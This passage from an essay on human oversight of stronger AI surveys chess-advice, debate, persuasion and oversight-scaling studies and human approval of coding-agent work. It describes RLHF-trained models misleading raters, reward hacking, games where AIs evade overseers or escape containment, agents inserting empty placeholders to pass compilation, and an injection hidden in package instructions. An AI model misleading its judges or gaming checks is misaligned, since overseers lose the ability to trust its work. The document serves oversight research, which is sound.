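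The events of 2026 matter mainly for the proof. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that any untrusted system could find very long formal proofs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom have since produced many of them, so this part of the programme's task looks much more achievable. But proofs in pure mathematics need no model of the physical world, so they are weak evidence about whether people can write a model that a superhuman planner will not exploit.

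The prospects therefore differ widely between fields. Engineers who run an electricity grid have good equations for it and can state the limits on voltage and frequency exactly. A proof that an AI's plan stays within those limits would be useful even if the engineers could not follow the plan. The nanosystem committee would need comparable equations for soil, weather and the human body, which nobody has.

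## People choosing among answers from stronger advisers: chess, debate and persuasion

Without such equations, the committee would have to rely partly on what its advisers told it. Researchers have measured how well people choose in that position, and how well weaker AI models do standing in for people. The studies mostly use games, quiz questions and short arguments, because researchers can score a choice only if somebody already knows the right answer. How well the chooser does depends a good deal on whether the advisers are trying to help. An honest adviser may be wrong, but it does not look for the mistake that the chooser is least likely to notice.

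### Chess with honest advisers

Chess is a convenient test because players' ratings put a number on the capability gap. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a player's average score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. If her rating is D points below the opponent's, she should average

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player 200 points behind should therefore average 24%, a player 400 points behind 9%, and a player 800 points behind 1%.

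When engines were only somewhat stronger than the best people, a person could add something by choosing among their suggestions. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which engine to consult and which lines to examine. Engines are now many hundreds of rating points stronger than anyone alive, and a person can add much less. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games end in draws.

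Suppose a player overrules her engine on five moves in every 100 and is right about one of them. She makes four mistakes by overruling it, and would have made only one by always agreeing. When an adviser is honest and much stronger than she is, being free to reject its advice can lose her games. But the rules of chess define the goal she and the engine share, whereas the battery company's directors still have to decide how much the river is worth.

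People can also narrow the gap by learning from the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. They looked for patterns in its internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another program improve and it seemed to be missing from games between people. Then they collected chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

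In one of these positions, most players would use a rook to continue attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name such ideas without oversimplifying them, so they taught by example. Four leading grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more puzzles.

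All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports gains of 6 to 42 percentage points, with each player given between 36 and 48 puzzles. With so few puzzles, a six-point gain could be a single extra correct answer, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result supports the idea that a tutor can bring a judge closer to a stronger planner. It is less encouraging for a committee of ordinary chemists, since the pupils were among the best players in the world and AlphaZero had no incentive to mislead them.

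### Chess with liars among the advisers

Yudkowsky had suggested testing what happens when some of the advisers do have such a reason. In 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane organised a version, which he described in *Deception Chess*. A weak player faces a computer that would normally beat him, and three stronger players advise him on every move. One adviser wants him to win and the other two want him to lose, but he does not know which is which.

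In the first game, the player had a rating of very roughly 850, the advisers about 1550 and the computer perhaps 1250. At those ratings, he should have averaged 9% against the computer on his own, while any of his advisers would have averaged about 85%. He won in two and a half hours. At the end he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

The player judged each move himself and did not try to work out whom to trust. He recognised many of the suggested moves as good although he would never have thought of them, which is what Christiano means by saying that checking is easier than making. He also avoided positions that looked risky, and treated it as a strong sign when all three advisers agreed. That was a good rule because the three had to include the honest adviser. But it worked only because he knew that one adviser was honest, and a company that buys critics from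 several developers has no such guarantee.

The liars also played their part badly. One gave almost entirely honest advice for most of the game, planning to betray the player after winning his trust, but the computer collapsed before he could. At one point he invented a worry about the player's queen to steer him away from a move that the honest adviser favoured. The worry turned out to be correct and probably saved the player from a serious mistake. Later the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn's position for a simple winning endgame, and everyone thought the suggestion too suspicious to follow.

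The gap was wider in the second game. The player was new to chess, while the advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com and the computer had an official rating of 1400. He lost at least one move early on because he was confused about chess notation. In the decisive position, one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but the player was running out of time, so he took the rook and lost. Afterwards he said he was sure the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying.

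The first player won despite trusting a liar, and the second lost even after eventually identifying one. Being able to judge moves seems to have mattered more than judging advisers. The organiser noticed that the beginner could not follow discussions more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to talk about general strategy, where the honest one found it harder to show that he was right. One commenter expected the same of AI advisers, since both sides can appeal to general principles and the right choice depends on details.

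Another commenter thought the trouble with notation made the second game a poor test. A critic replied that people who rely on superhuman advisers will also misunderstand basic things, and that good advisers should notice and stop to explain. Both points seem fair. The organiser never managed a third game, so any conclusions rest on two games with different players, opponents and gaps in skill.

### Two advisers who argue

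Research with larger samples mostly concerns debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

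People can get useful help from a single adviser that makes honest mistakes, since each can catch some of the other's errors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult tasks. The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

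The debate experiments of 2024 introduced advisers who argued for wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a passage the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges answer questions about the passage, and the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Much of this gain may have come from the debaters quoting the text, since the advantage weakened when judges could read it themselves.

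*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything the advisers saw but was less able to reason about it. The judges were weaker language models instead of people. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, but it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question unaided.

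That random assignment greatly affects the comparison. If a coin flip decides which answer a consultant defends, a judge who believes everything it tells her will be right half the time. If the consultant defends the answer it thinks is correct, she will be right as often as the consultant is. So debate has a large advantage over a single adviser that lies half the time, and perhaps none over an honest one. People choosing among an AI's plans won't know which case applies to them.

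### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped the requirement that a debater lie. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, the same model in another role, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract visual puzzles, whose solutions a computer could check.

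Each judge's score averages how well she identifies right answers and how well she identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone and the change in the judge's score, in percentage points, when a critic joined the adviser.

| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change from adding a critic |
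|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are no larger than chance would produce. The gap in problem-solving ability does not predict which judges benefit. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge then checked what the critic said. They offer this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Where the critic made no difference, the judges checked much less once they had a critic, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise.

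The benefit came mostly from a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in how often judges approved wrong solutions. In the approval calculation for the nanosystem, that would modestly raise the chance of rejecting a dangerous design. One independent criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

This supports using AI critics, as Drexler proposes, wherever somebody can confirm what they report. For example, a critic of a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and even a weak judge can run the program on that input. But the battery company's directors could not easily check a claim about how 40,000 machine settings interact. They would have to rely on the critics' testimony, and judges who did that in these experiments gained nothing. The critics in the experiments also had no instructions to deceive anyone.

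### Human judges with something to unlearn

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten subjects in science and technology that few non-specialists know well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken view.

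Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single adviser, who argued for either the true or the false statement, the share did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate may be less impressive than it looks, because answering again at random would have raised the share to about 50%, less than eight percentage points below the result with debate.

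The final figure is the most relevant to whether choosing keeps people safe. If the false statement had been a lethal plan, these judges would have picked it 42% of the time, even with an equally able opponent arguing against it. They had only a few hundred words to go on, and probably little reason to try very hard, so a committee with a month and its own laboratory should do better. But the debaters were arguing about established facts, which anyone can look up. In a dispute about a new molecule, there would be no established answer to check.

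Carro and colleagues found two simple ways to improve accuracy. The first was to rely only on confident choices. In the groups that had read a debate, 61.3% of all choices were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of the choices met that threshold. The second was to combine several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate made no difference.

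In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19 assessed 121 claims about it, with help from either a debate or a single adviser. Debate can apparently help people overcome a prior opinion, at least when the facts are on record.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. A company might well prefer AI judges, since a person cannot read a debate about every small decision. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues then instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the subject, as a stand-in for prejudice. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 held its false belief slightly more firmly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

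Panels of AI judges did better when they were more varied. When seven judges with different models and personas discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the panel was seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. This fits Drexler's advice that critics should differ in training and knowledge.

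### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one model is the overseer and another tries to get past it. In Mafia, a party game, the players try to work out which of them is secretly the villain. In the other three, the overseer judges a debate, inspects programs for planted faults, or tries to keep an AI contained in a fictional scenario.

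Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, and plotted them against a general rating based on people's preferences between chatbots. Models with higher general ratings were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, as Irving's proposal would lead one to hope. On one of the four sets of questions, however, more capable judges did no better.

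With the programs that had planted faults, by contrast, opponents improved faster than overseers. The reason was partly reassuring. More capable models more often produced a program that met the rules of the game, but when they did, the overseer found the fault about as often as before.

An overseer too far behind a model to check it directly could work through intermediaries, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one and, if that one passed, using it to check the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable, and both sides' ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. An overseer 400 points behind then plays as if 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With one model halfway between, each overseer is 200 points behind, plays as if 100 points ahead, and wins 64% of the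 time, so both steps succeed 41% of the time. With three evenly spaced models in between, the figure falls to 33% because there are more steps that can fail. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, a single intermediary lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the ratings from their games, using the best number of steps, to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. They estimated 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the planted faults and 9.4% for the containment scenario. Success becomes less likely as the gap widens. The researchers compare such figures with the American rule that aircraft must have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight.

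These are estimates from lines fitted to games between models, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The favourable result for debate also depends on the two debaters opposing each other, whereas Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to cooperate. Engels and colleagues set that possibility aside. Their work is still useful because it treats the success of oversight as a matter of degree. For some tasks, small steps in capability between planner and judge may keep a meaningful chance of success, while for others no step size would help much.

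### Training on people's approval

In most of these experiments the advisers were already built, but developers also use people's judgements to make advisers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from people's ratings of a model's answers. An answer can get a good rating because it is right, or because it seems right to someone with a few minutes to decide.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions about long texts and to programming problems were correct, then compared their judgments with the true answers. After ordinary RLHF, the model was better at convincing people that its answers were correct but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3%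 on the programming problems.

Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. The study measured, on a small scale, the problem with proxies that worries Christiano. This kind of training produces more overrated plans, which the optimizer's curse already leads people to pick. It also bears on the results of every experiment above, since a judge who catches 80% of an adviser's errors today may catch fewer after the adviser has trained on her verdicts. The judges in this study had little time, and more would probably have helped them.

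Adding a critic during training may slow the decline. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training soon overtook it. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, its ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a critic trained alongside the model argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

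At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic's advantage was small, but Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when to stop. Even when the researchers instructed models to misbehave, training with a critic improved accuracy more than training without one.

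The researchers also had to limit the length of the critic's criticisms. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that training two systems against each other will mislead the judge unless somebody adds such limits. They mention another group's similar study, in which the model's answers improved while the critic increasingly won with baseless objections. Both teams used an AI judge, so it is uncertain how well a critic would protect people, who tire more easily and have less patience for mathematics.

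### Advisers who are better at persuading

If the person choosing is open to influence, an adviser can talk her into accepting a flawed plan without hiding the flaw. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI models are in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI model trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again.

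The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it by a further 4.6 points. Of people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

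The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human message length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People who read more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

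In another study, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Policy proposals have no known right answer, so these results do not show that people made worse decisions. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a second decision about giving, made about four and a half months after the first. This fading helps a voter who has time to reconsider, but not a director who signs an irreversible contract the same afternoon. Most people also care less about money and votes on a screen than about a decision on their own factory, where they might argue back harder.

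The finding about volume suggests that an easy precaution is to cap how much a planner may write in favour of its own plan and how quickly it may reply. Kenton and colleagues' limit on how much the critic could write helped in much the same way. But a complicated plan may need a long explanation, and a critic limited to 50 words may have to leave out the most important fact.

### Learning whom to trust

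People who deal with the same adviser for years might learn how far to rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard, and people in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant answered all of them, discussed five with an AI assistant, and could change those answers afterwards. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or was right half the time, depending on the participant. The fifth discussion measured how much participants now trusted it.

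When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they learned which assistant to trust. They followed the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they did not learn. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as meaningful. People seem to begin with high trust and lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes.

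The assistant's arguments did little to help people tell truth from falsehood. True claims had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% of the time versus 65%), and a good record raised their trust in an AI more than in a person.

The stakes were small, but feedback made a large difference, and the nanosystem committee might get none until it was too late. It should get some beforehand by asking its advisers about designs whose faults it already knows. But a good record can also mislead. In the first of these experiments, an assistant that had been right in all four early discussions could still persuade people of a false answer in the fifth, significantly more often than chance. The patient liar in the chess game had planned to do the same.

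## Programmers approving the work of AI agents

Programmers who rely on AI advisers usually get feedback quickly, because code either runs or fails. Many of them already work roughly as Drexler recommends, choosing among plans that AI proposes. In his essay on open agencies, he wrote that people often use AI this way, as when a travel planner suggests trips and books the one they pick, and argued that "the pattern scales". Software development is probably the widest test of that claim so far.

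### Where a person can refuse

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants discount codes to expire at midnight in the customer's time zone instead of the shop's. She gives this task to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model can read her files, edit them and run commands on her computer. If she asks for a plan first, the agent searches the code and describes what it would change. She can accept the plan, reject it or ask for another.

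The agent then starts work. Under the original settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", it asks her permission before writing to any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Once the new code passes its tests, she submits a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shop's main code. A colleague reads it and approves it or asks for changes. If customers complain later, the shop can usually restore the old version.

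People and agents divide the decisions in Claude Code sessions much as Drexler would like. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led the agent to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users who seemed expert in the subject got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices, and were about twice as likely to finish with verifiable success, such as passing tests. These findings rely on a model's judgements of transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

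### Approving commands

Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. To compare people with an automatic check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

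Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Only six commands that a tester refused got past the classifier, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

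If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who answers 100 a day will meet a dangerous one about every ten working days. At the testers' rate, she would approve one about every 12 working days, while the classifier would let one through about every 90.

The testers weren't risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people get tired of confirming things, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks hidden in text that an agent reads. For example, the instructions for a malicious software package might include a step to download some files before running the tests, which looks like ordinary work.

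In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% with experience, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which can work well as long as they keep watching.

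In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people still make a real choice when the agent asks them about something larger than a command. The figure doesn't measure how well they catch dangerous plans, because some rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user had in mind.

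### Reviewing finished changes

A pull request lets a second person review a code change and reject it before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines these reviews at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

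The researchers compared developers' monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level in their main estimate. Raw average output per developer more than doubled. The tools were not randomly assigned, and some of the researchers' other methods gave much smaller gains.

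The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

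For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it now handled about 310. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number on which a person commented also rose, from about 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more but still falling behind. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The researchers could not tell whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading.

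Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with code just because AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review as the human-written ones. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to need a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but such measures miss slow-growing problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated the cause of the changes in review. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so managers who looked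 only at the target would have seen output rise without noticing that code was getting less review. Christiano expects reliance on proxies to hide problems in the same way on a much larger scale.

Review is less consistent in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. It found that another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as before coding agents appeared. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests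 written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun's own code was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to write most of the instructions for freeing memory. Memory mistakes had caused many crashes, so Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

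Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude translated all of Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The change added 1,009,272 lines. A reviewer covering 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read it. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand, so reading all of it would have taken about a third of the labour he saved.

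Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's test suite was written in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. It made more than a million checks. He confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new code only after all of them passed on every supported system.

Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed code that would free the same memory twice.

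Sumner read the translation guide and compared much of the new code with the old by hand, but spent most of his time watching the process. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. At one point the agents were replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders to get the code to compile, and writing long comments to justify other workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and this stopped within hours.

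After the code was merged, Sumner first offered it as a preview that users could choose to install. Claude Code switched to the new version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of this in his own copy while the latest official release of Bun was still the old version. Sumner's team also ran automated security reviews and fed the program enormous amounts of machine-generated input to look for crashes.

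By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the new version had fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Several of the 19 came from lines that look almost the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, Rust removed a check from the finished program, as it is designed to do, along with a necessary step inside the check. The version that developers use for testing worked correctly. Someone comparing the two lines could easily have approved the new one.

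Sumner had an advantage most projects lack, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. The battery factory has no earlier version for the planners to reproduce, and a team building a new program has to decide what to test. The writers and reviewers were also copies of one model, so they could miss the same mistakes.

### Whether the human choice will last

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would remove this kind of human approval. He reasoned that having a person approve each action is slow and expensive, so firms that let their systems act directly would beat those that don't. He also expected systems that act to become more intelligent, since they can learn to choose what data to gather and what to compute.

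The evidence on speed supports him. Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that human oversight of every command "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Among business customers, users of the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the busiest teams may have been the most likely to adopt it. Before Anthropic changed the default, many users had already turned off permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started without them.

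Drexler replies that large projects need review for their own sake, and that merging planning, decisions, work and auditing into "a single opaque process" would be costly and any gain in simplicity "illusory". Sumner and the company that He and colleagues studied both kept separate reviewers, and Anthropic added a separate check on each command. In all three cases, however, AI systems took over much of the checking, and in Claude Code's automatic mode the classifier also decides whether a command can run.

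His distinction between tactical and strategic decisions fits the evidence better. People have largely stopped judging single commands, where speed matters and each request is dull, but they still reject two plans in five. Their review of finished changes falls in between and is becoming less thorough. Practice in 2025 and 2026 therefore points toward people making fewer choices that each cover much more work, such as Sumner's decision to merge a million lines.

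Most of these decisions were within the reviewers' abilities. The testers could have recognised the dangerous command if they had read it carefully, and the typical pull request at the company was only 61 lines long by April 2026. The reviewers ran short of attention, and companies can help by asking people less often and about more important things. But a plan for a month of work is harder to judge than a single command, and a programmer can reject it for a good reason only if she understands what it would do.
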